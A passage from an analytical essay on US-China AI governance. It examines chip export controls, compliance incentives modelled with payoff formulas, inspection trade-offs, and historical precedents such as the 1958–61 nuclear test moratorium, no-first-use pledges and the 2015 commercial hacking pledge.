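The complaint about fairness is strongest over American controls on exports of advanced chips. If a powerful model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, the danger would be the same whether a company trained it in California or in Hangzhou. A safety rule would cover both companies, but chip controls hold back only the Chinese one, so critics see them as a rule aimed at rivals. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the aim of keeping American dominance and stopping China from catching up still shapes the debate in Washington. The analysis cites a May 2026 article in which Anthropic, an American AI company known for its work on safety, called for measures to slow China's AI development.

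Chinese ministries make the same complaint about other restrictions. When the United States ordered its civilian agencies in October 2026 to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Restrictions also affect third countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a rule issued in November requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, because the chips might be diverted to China.

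McGuire gives the American reply that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, and that AI is no different. He regards modern models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made. He says China smuggles American chips and would use a narrower gap to threaten the United States. Specialists disagree about his claim that tighter export controls would help bring about a safety agreement. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* found some who thought the dialogue would require tighter controls and others who thought it would require looser ones.

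McGuire reasonably defends the controls as competition, but largely concedes that they are not a neutral safety measure. The government that imposes them will have more trouble convincing China that its safety proposals are sincere. But a country that never promised to sell its chips breaks no agreement by withholding them. China also restricts technology for its own security. In October 2026 it proposed curbs on technology exports, including AI, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

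### How a leading state might prove its restraint

Some of this distrust might ease if the leading state could show that it wouldn't abuse its lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme case in which the United States gains an AI system powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. They are not sure this could happen, but they worry that a rival that thought it could might start a war to prevent it.

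Promises alone would not reassure such a rival. Suppose an aggressive government would gain *V* by using its advantage and lose *m* by breaking its word. Using the advantage is then worth *V* − *m* and holding back is worth 0, so the government holds back only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If the gain is 100 and the damage to its reputation is 30, the government is still 70 better off using its advantage.

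Spending money to show good faith doesn't help either if the money is gone whether the government later chooses aggression or restraint. The government would get *V* − *m* from aggression and −*m* from restraint, so the difference would still be *V*. An aggressive government would pay to avoid an attack while it waited for its advantage.

Patell and Guest therefore look for valuable things that a government could put at risk and recover by behaving well. One idea is to house a large number of American AI chips in a country outside American control. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The loss would have to exceed *V*, but a country with very powerful AI might hardly notice it, or might take the chips back by force. The idea also conflicts with current policy, which restricts where advanced chips may go.

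They also suggest more modest steps. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide how AI models behave, or give Congress more control over first strikes. But a later government might abandon these measures, and rivals would find it very hard to check that no secret, unrestricted model existed.

A rival is easier to dissuade from war when it is uncertain. To have a reason for war, it must believe that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it. If the rival gives each a probability of one half and treats them as independent, the chance of all three is one in eight. War would then make sense only if the rival expected to lose less from it than an eighth of what it would lose if the United States used its advantage. Weak reassurances could be enough to dissuade it from fighting.

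Even if the United States kept a promise not to destroy other countries, that would answer only part of the complaint, because it could still dominate the world's AI industry and decide who gets its chips.

### Lopsided rules that still reduce a danger

The history supports the claim that leading states write rules to suit themselves, but that doesn't mean other states should reject those rules. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty barred its parties from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, after the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out many such tests. China, which was a year away from its first test, denounced the treaty as a fraud. The treaty did favour the countries that were ahead, but it also reduced radioactive fallout for everyone, including people in China.

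The same can hold for AI. Suppose that Arden is ahead of Borland, and that an AI disaster would do 100 units of harm to each. A rule that lowers the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 2 per cent is worth 8 units to each. If obeying it sets Arden back 1 unit and Borland 5, Arden gains 7 overall and Borland gains 3. The rule favours Arden, but Borland is still better off with it. If obeying it instead set Borland back 9, Borland would lose 1 overall and should refuse unless Arden compensated it, which Arden could easily do, perhaps with access to chips. The argument fails if Borland cares mostly about relative gains, because Arden gains more in both cases.

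Non-nuclear states seem to have reasoned roughly this way. Nearly all of them joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely despite their disappointment over disarmament. They presumably thought it would be worse if their neighbours had the bomb. China attacked the treaty in the 1960s but joined in 1992 and now wants to strengthen its authority, although states are more likely to support rules that favour them, as this treaty favours China.

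Some Chinese scholars also see arms control as more than a contest. In *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定* ("Arms control and global strategic stability in great-power competition"), Wu Riqiang argues that the Cuban missile crisis and a series of false alarms made both superpowers recognise the danger of nuclear war, and that the agreements they then reached kept the world broadly stable. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a similar case for AI in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), arguing that the two countries can cooperate on practical safety measures while they continue to compete.

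## The view that rivals can keep limits both want and can check

Wu's reading of the Cold War doesn't require the superpowers to have trusted each other. Rivals can keep a limit if each values mutual restraint above a secret lead and would catch the other cheating in time to respond. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, trace the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who treated war as a contest in which some outcomes are better for both sides. People who hold this view can accept Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China would cheat if it stood to gain. They would say the same of the United States, and would look for an agreement under which neither country would gain by cheating.

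### When compliance pays

The payoff tables for Arden and Borland covered a single choice. An agreement lasts, so each side chooses again in every period, and a state that cheats today puts all the later periods at risk. Suppose that Borland abandons the agreement for good if it detects a violation. Arden's choice then depends on five quantities (*p* and *d* have new meanings here, and the values are only illustrations):

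| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | Arden's extra gain in a period when it cheats | 1 |
| *q* | Chance that Borland detects the cheating in that period | 0.1 |
| *c* | Arden's payoff per period while both comply | 3 |
| *p* | Arden's payoff per period after the agreement collapses | 1 |
| *d* | Discount factor, or what a unit due next period is worth now | 0.9 |

If Arden always complies, it gets *c* now, *dc* next period, *d*²*c* after that and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *d*). If it cheats once and then goes back to complying, it gets

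*c* + *g* + *d*[*qp* + (1 − *q*)*c*]/(1 − *d*).

Compliance is at least as good when

*g* ≤ *dq*(*c* − *p*)/(1 − *d*).

The right-hand side is the loss from a collapse, *d*(*c* − *p*)/(1 − *d*), multiplied by the chance of detection. Arden faces the same choice every period, so if it can't gain by cheating once, it can't gain by cheating repeatedly.

In the example, a collapse would cost Arden 18, so a one-in-ten chance of collapse deters cheating up to a threshold gain of 1.8. Arden would gain only 1 by cheating, so it complies. If Borland's monitoring becomes half as good, the threshold falls to 0.9 and Arden cheats, although neither government has changed its aims. Impatience also lowers the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.8, perhaps because Arden's leaders expect to lose office soon, the threshold is 0.8 even with the better monitoring.

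The formula fails if cheating can put a state beyond punishment. Suppose that 12 undetected periods of secret work would win the race. Arden would escape detection for that long with probability 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent, at *q* = 0.1, and 54 per cent at *q* = 0.05. In the example, complying for ever is worth 30 to Arden. At *q* = 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than about 79 when it comes, because Borland would probably catch Arden first and victory is 12 periods away. A government that would merely like to be ahead would therefore comply, but one that expected victory to settle every future dispute in its favour might cheat.

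### How long a state has to respond

Detection is useful only if the other side still has time to act. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how that time might change during a pause in AI development. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less to learn from it as the gap closed, so it would need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

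The leader's extra time doesn't last. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. By month 24, a follower that broke the agreement could catch up in 5.74 months. As the time to respond shrinks, countries need closer monitoring, which eventually costs more than a country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this happens at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Joint safety research that each side could verify would extend the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because it makes cooperation more valuable.

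Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan takes many of the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present them as estimates of real countries. The exact number of months matters less than the risk that an agreement could be safe when signed and become unsafe while both governments are obeying it. That risk bears on the group's own proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China.

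Gan counts the cost of monitoring in resources. For many governments the larger cost is what the inspectors would learn.

### Why inspection can make a state less safe

Armies are expensive, and two rivals that cut their forces equally would keep the same balance for less money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom do this. They argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival may also reveal information the rival could use against the inspected state. Fear of cheating isn't a full explanation, they argue, because a state can prove that it is complying by allowing inspections.

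In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another monitors it. For a deal to hold, monitoring must be good enough to deter secret arming, much as in the formula above, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learned. If inspection revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could allow more access. When inspection also exposes military weaknesses, there may be no level of access that satisfies both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find that the main results hold when both states can arm.

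The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the model well. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw the shortages.

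Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a grimmer case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had concealed the weapons, but that office also protected Saddam's life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and that conclusion contributed to the 2003 invasion. Saddam did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so only permanent inspections could have supported a deal.

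The trade-off sometimes eased in Cold War negotiations. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded in 1972, by which time satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. For the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device, which distinguished the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons. They know of no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm.

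The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so Coe and Vaynman chose important cases. But the figure doesn't show that fear of inspection caused that spending, and Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty suggests that governments also turn down limits because they hope to win.

The theory changes how one should judge a state that refuses inspectors. The state may be hiding a violation, or it may fear that its rival will exploit the agreement by using inspections to find targets.

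### Technologies that resist limits

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they will learn more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

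| | Few uses | Used throughout the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits that satellites could check | Warships: limits that spies could check |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspections | Satellites and cyber weapons: almost no limits on the technology |

Nuclear technology shows that dual use alone doesn't prevent an agreement. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to limit. The superpowers discussed a ban in the late 1970s, but the talks failed. The Soviets had wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one.

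Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" as satellites. Like Dodge and Hochberg, they think inspectors would struggle to tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and they add that the access needed to do so would expose military and commercial secrets. But they think a technology's position can change. Early space rockets and nuclear missiles stood on similar launch pads and became easy to tell apart only after the superpowers began putting the missiles in underground silos. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and give military AI recognisable features, such as separate hardware or digital watermarks. A state could get around this by using an unmarked civilian model for military work, so the cartel would need a way to catch members doing this.

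Their pessimism applies most strongly to the uses of AI. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that training a leading model is more visible, because it takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity at one or a few sites. But the same data centre may also serve intelligence agencies and commercial customers, so Daley puts it somewhere between a missile silo and a biotechnology plant. Engineers as much as diplomats will have to work out whether technical tools can separate evidence of compliance from everything else.

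### What each side could gain

Rivals also have to want a limit. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. He expects accidents, misuse or war if nobody restrains that competition, and wants common safety standards, ways to verify them and rewards for compliance. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological or chemical weapons. But he expects AI's civilian value to make such cooperation extremely difficult.

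In the compliance formula, dangers like these lower *p*, the payoff after a collapse. If unrestrained racing might end in disaster for everyone, Arden has more to lose when Borland catches it. In the example, if *p* falls from 1 to 0, the threshold rises from 1.8 to 2.7. The incentive to comply grows only if the danger comes from the race, because an agreement that left the same risk in place would also lower *c*.

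Daley proposes an agreement less restrictive than a cap. The United States and China would declare any training run above an agreed size before starting it and let the other side monitor it, but both could keep building. Each would give up only the ability to surprise the other. Daley thinks this is plausible if both expect to keep advancing, neither expects a small lead to last, and the burden of an emergency effort to answer a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. The notice must come early, because a government that discovers a secret run after its rival has trained and copied the model has had no warning.

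Even this modest arrangement could become hard to sustain. AI tools that help monitors spot a hidden training run can also help them infer a rival's plans from harmless records. The rival then supplies less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and strengthens domestic opponents who demand closer inspection. Daley compares this with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

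### Whether one side could win for good

All of this assumes that the rivals will still need each other's restraint later. If the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI could permanently dominate the others, it would have no reason to fear later punishment or value promises of future cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents this objection as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone to make its systems safer therefore loses security, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. But this measure of security leaves out disasters that harm both countries, so the model can't show that governments that fear such a disaster would behave the same way.

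Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the prize and the danger into one condition. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Cheating doesn't pay if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × cheat's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and an open race has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state should cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think that reasonably quick detection would make such confidence unlikely. The result depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If it is worth 5, a 22 per cent chance of winning is enough to justify cheating, and only a risk of catastrophe above 60 per cent would deter a state with even odds of winning. Each government would also use its own estimate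 of the danger, so one that dismissed the risk might cheat on a partner that took it seriously.

Fearon replies that the prize is smaller than people suppose, because AI is unlikely to cancel the effect of nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads almost at once, in an operation it could never rehearse. The defender could also add decoys, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country, for example by boat, where even missile defence made nearly perfect by AI would not stop them.

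This is a strong argument against the idea that an AI lead would allow one nuclear power to conquer another. It is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. It also does not rule out lasting economic dominance, which some governments might value enough to cheat. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government convinced that a decisive lead was close might cheat even if Fearon was right.

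Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that anyone will win outright, but for a different reason. They expect the major powers to reach important advances at nearly the same time and to remain unsure how long any lead will last. They cite the progress of Chinese models despite American export controls, but their expectation is still an assumption about the future. McGuire's estimate of the American lead is consistent with that assumption, unless AI progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months is decisive.

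Uncertainty about who will win makes an agreement easier to reach. Daley concedes that a country sure of a lasting lead would have no reason to accept monitoring, even though the country behind might welcome it. This is a problem for McGuire's plan to widen the American lead before bargaining, because a wider lead could persuade Washington that it no longer needed limits.

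## The view that pledges nobody can check are still worth having

Governments that can't agree on monitoring can still exchange promises, and they often have. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Defenders of such promises expect them to work slowly, by changing what governments regard as normal and by helping cautious officials win arguments. They also think some kinds prevent accidents, even between enemies. Few of them think a promise would stop a government determined to cheat, and critics object that governments lose nothing by making or breaking one.

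### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how norms spread. A norm starts with norm entrepreneurs, the people, groups or states that try to persuade others to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, became one after the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the Red Cross, and the campaign led to the first Geneva Convention. If enough states adopt a norm, a "cascade" follows, in which other governments join even without pressure from their own citizens. In the last stage, officials follow the norm out of habit and no longer argue about it.

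Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively estimate that a norm starts to spread quickly once about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so over the next 20 years. About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and roughly twice as many had backed the treaty by December.

The number of states that support a norm matters little for a pledge between the United States and China. Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm needs its "critical states", those whose absence would defeat its purpose. The landmine ban spread without the United States, but a limit on advanced AI that left out either country would fail to achieve much of its purpose. Support for a norm can also shrink. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the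 landmine treaty.

### Reputation and officials at home

Before a norm becomes a habit, governments follow it largely because they care what others think of them. A government with a bad reputation loses trust that it needs for other deals, and its own citizens may think less of it. Finnemore and Sikkink treat the excuses governments make for not following a norm as evidence of this. For example, the United States explained why it still needed landmines in Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if nobody had objected. Wan and colleagues say the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed, has damaged the reputation of countries that use them, but they don't measure the damage. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons despite the ban.

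Breaking a pledge damages a government's reputation only if someone finds out. As with the threat of reprisal, a small chance of discovery can deter a government that has enough to lose. But if the violation would come to light only when historians open the archives, that chance is close to zero for everyone now in office, and even the prospect of lasting disgrace deters nobody.

Officials can press their own government to keep a pledge even if foreigners can't tell whether it does. Finnemore and Sikkink describe people in a domestic minority who cite an international norm to strengthen their case. An officer who thinks a weapon is unsafe can point out that the president promised not to build it, and colleagues will know whether the promise is being kept. This works best where officials can object without ruining their careers, so it probably restrains open governments more than closed ones.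 Dodge's complaint about compliance asymmetry is much the same.

### Preventing accidents

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or notice of an incident, that reduces misjudgement without limiting capability. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) counts the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China discussed in September 2026 as measures of this kind. She points out that they have no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI work or change the balance between the two countries. She would judge them by whether they make accidental escalation less likely.

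Pledges such as warning a rival of a malfunction can survive without verification because there is little to gain from cheating. A navy that gives the warning protects its own ships too. The danger that rivals will misread each other is real. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

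The closest precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude that the two governments can sustain such talks if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some use in them. However, China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. China could easily express its anger by stopping the talks, and it did so when the risk of a collision was unusually high.

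### What a cheap promise can tell a rival

Critics expect states to adopt norms in public, for reputation or a place in the discussions, without changing their behaviour. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, calls this "norm signalling".

Whether a pledge carries any information depends on who would be willing to make it. Suppose Arden thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Borland sincerely means to hold back from building a weapon. If every government would make the pledge, sincere or not, Borland's promise leaves that figure at 40 per cent. Now suppose a sincere government would always make it, but an insincere one would do so only half the time, because it fears trouble at home when it breaks its word. After hearing the pledge, Arden should put the chance at

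0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.57.

In the assurance game described earlier, restraint is the better choice for Arden when this chance is above one half, so the pledge would change what Arden does. The pledge would not be enough in the version where restraining alone is disastrous, because the chance there must be above seven-eighths.

A pledge is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere government would find it awkward to make. This is a problem for the Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations*, which recommends unilateral gestures that are politically easy at home and fit what a government already wants. Governments are more likely to make such gestures, but an insincere government could make them just as easily as a sincere one.

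### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, provided the Soviet Union did not resume its own. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days. Eisenhower said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this relieved the United States of any obligation, but that the country would hold back "for the time being". The Soviet tests then ended, and for nearly three years none of the three governments set off a full nuclear explosion.

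No treaty required the moratorium on nuclear tests, and the system for checking it had not been built. American officials had based their estimate of how well a monitoring network would detect underground tests largely on a single explosion, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, a record of their debate over whether to extend the moratorium. There was also pressure at home to end it. Time reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued on television in the autumn of 1959 that the country should resume testing, perhaps underground.

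Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced on 29 December that the moratorium would lapse in two days. The United States would then be "free to resume" testing, but it would announce any tests beforehand and continue its weapons research. That research included secret experiments at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1960 and 1961, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. The public learned of them decades later. The Soviet government had said in August 1959 that it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had not joined any moratorium, exploded four devices between February 1960 and April 1961.

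Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs, later recalled that Nikita Khrushchev told the weapons scientists in July 1961 that they would test again that autumn, while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. Moscow announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out over 50 more tests, including the largest man-made explosion ever, of about 50 megatons. A programme of that size takes months to prepare. The United States carried out a small underground test on 15 September but was not ready for a series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

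Both sides of the debate can use this episode. It is hard to call the Soviet resumption of testing a plain violation, because the Soviet Union broke its own stated condition only if French tests didn't count as Western ones, and Eisenhower had already said that the United States was no longer bound. But the Soviet government did exploit the moratorium. It prepared in secret while its rival's test organisation ran down, and so gained a lead of more than seven months in atmospheric testing. Still, an informal promise had stopped nearly all testing by three hostile or wary governments for 34 months. It lasted while each of them wanted to avoid the blame for testing first and outsiders could detect a large explosion within days, though they couldn't see the preparations in the same way.

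### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

In June 1982, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised in a message to the United Nations that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise suited the Soviet Union because its alliance, the Warsaw Pact, had larger conventional forces in Europe than NATO. NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first and refused to match the pledge.

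Western governments doubted the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but at the time they had little evidence. After German reunification in 1990, the West German military went through the East German army's files. The files describe exercises and plans for a rapid offensive into Western Europe with early and heavy use of nuclear weapons, and many of the analysts who studied them concluded that the pledge had not governed military planning. They don't quite prove bad faith. Many of the plans that later became public are older than the pledge, and in a Polish exercise from 1979, which Poland's government released in 2005, the Warsaw Pact's nuclear strikes come after a NATO one. Armies also plan for things their governments hope to avoid. But the files do undermine the idea that the pledge made the Soviet army reorganise itself to fight without using nuclear weapons first. Russia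 abandoned the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces had become weak.

China made the same promise on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, and has never withdrawn it. There is better reason to believe China, because for decades its forces were consistent with the pledge. Its arsenal was small, and it was thought to keep most warheads apart from the missiles, which is poorly suited to a surprise attack. Its recent build-up has weakened this argument. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes continuing uncertainty about China's motives, which a missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 underlined. A larger arsenal doesn't contradict the pledge, since a country that expects to be hit first needs enough weapons to survive the attack. But warheads ready to launch quickly could be used for retaliation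 or a first strike, so outsiders can infer less from China's forces than they once could.

Neither pledge has faced a decisive test. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, not even those that openly reserve the right to use them first, so China's restraint is very weak evidence that its pledge is the cause.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama announced a "common understanding" with Xi Jinping on the theft of business secrets (Obama 2015). According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking in order to give companies a competitive advantage. The two governments also agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial meetings twice a year.

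The promise restricted China more than the United States. Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain anyway, and the wording left both countries free to spy on foreign companies for national security. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 had shown the United States doing this.

The best-known evidence on what happened next is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It examines 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. In total, 182 of the break-ins were in American organisations' networks. FireEye counted more than 60 break-ins in February 2013 and only a handful in April 2016, according to The Hill's *China’s anti-hacking pledge put to the test*.

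Comparing those two months would greatly overstate the pledge's effect, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke. NDTV reported that the steepest fall came in the summer before the summit. FireEye suspected that Chinese hackers may have reduced their activity to spare Xi embarrassment during the visit. If that had been the only reason, the numbers should have recovered afterwards, but they had not by the following spring.

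There are several other explanations:

- **American pressure.** FireEye had publicly traced years of theft to a Chinese army unit in 2013, and in May 2014 US prosecutors charged five of the army's officers. In the weeks before the summit, the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited all of these in an interview that Fortune (2016) carried.
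- **Reform in China.** Xi was bringing the army's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends. The Strategist adds that after a reorganisation in December 2015 the army probably turned its hackers from commercial theft to military work.
- **Low value.** Some former US officials and security experts who spoke to MIT Technology Review doubted that purely commercial theft had ever been a priority for China's central government. If so, Xi gave up little.
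- **Better concealment.** FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected. The Council on Foreign Relations found that much of the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more selective and more skilled.

FireEye's figures also cover all break-ins, not just theft for the benefit of companies. After the pledge, it saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan, but some of them sought navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses. The pledge itself was weak here because a violation depended on the thief's intent. In April 2018, CNAS (2018) found fairly little evidence of intrusions that plainly broke the pledge, and said the ambiguity made violations hard to show.

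The accusations soon became firmer. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in November 2017 US prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, with hacking companies including Siemens for commercial advantage. A year later Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Experts consulted by C4ISRNET (2018) linked the change to the trade war, which gave China more reason to steal technology. But Joyce also said the number of attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?*.

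In December 2018 the United States charged two more men with breaking into firms that manage other companies' data. Prosecutors said the men acted on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security and dated the campaign from about 2014. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the hacking violated China's 2015 promise. Britain accused China of breaking similar promises to itself and the G20, as SecurityWeek reported. If these allegations are correct, at least one Chinese operation continued despite the pledge.

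The pledge may still have been worth having. It gave Britain and the United States a common standard to accuse China of breaking, roughly as Finnemore and Sikkink would predict, but the accusations didn't end the stealing.

### What made the difference

| Pledge | What outsiders could see | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Large explosions, within days; preparations, hardly at all | Almost fully, for 34 months |
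| Soviet no first use | Very little until the archives opened | Never tested in war; seems to have changed plans little |
| Chinese no first use | The size of the force and, less clearly, its readiness | Never tested in war; forces fitted the pledge for decades, now disputed |
| Commercial hacking | Some break-ins, often months or years later | In part, for two or three years |

The moratorium and the hacking pledge caused, or at least coincided with, the most visible changes in conduct. Both were unverified only in the sense that no inspectors were involved, since the other side had some independent means of checking compliance. The Soviet promise of 1982 comes closest to a pledge that nobody could check, and there is the least evidence that it changed conduct.

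Visibility alone was not enough. The moratorium and the hacking pledge both held while they suited the governments for other reasons, and weakened when relations got worse, over Berlin in 1961 and over trade in 2018. The threat of sanctions probably did more to restrain Chinese hackers than the wording Obama and Xi agreed on. Defenders of unverified pledges can fairly reply that the wording let Xi concede without seeming to give in to a threat, but the evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the wording from that of the threat.

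A broken pledge also did more damage the more the other side had come to rely on it. American companies still had good reason to defend their networks after 2015, so they were not helpless when the hacking resumed. By 1961 the United States had let its ability to test in the atmosphere decline, although Eisenhower had said almost two years earlier that the moratorium was over. It could have kept test crews and equipment ready without breaking any promise, and the Soviet Union would then have had much less to gain from suddenly resuming tests.

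## Has cheating on arms treaties paid?

The Soviet Union broke no treaty when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and sceptics of AI agreements rely more on cases in which a state did break or evade one. Dodge and Hochberg cite German rearmament after the First World War and the Soviet record in the Cold War, and the R Street Institute adds the Japanese navy and Soviet biological weapons. Judging whether a state benefited from cheating requires knowing what the treaty forbade, how the state got around it, how long others took to find out, what the state gained and what happened next.

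### German rearmament

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men. It also forbade Germany to make or buy aircraft, tanks and submarines, and the Allies sent inspectors to make sure German factories switched to civilian work.

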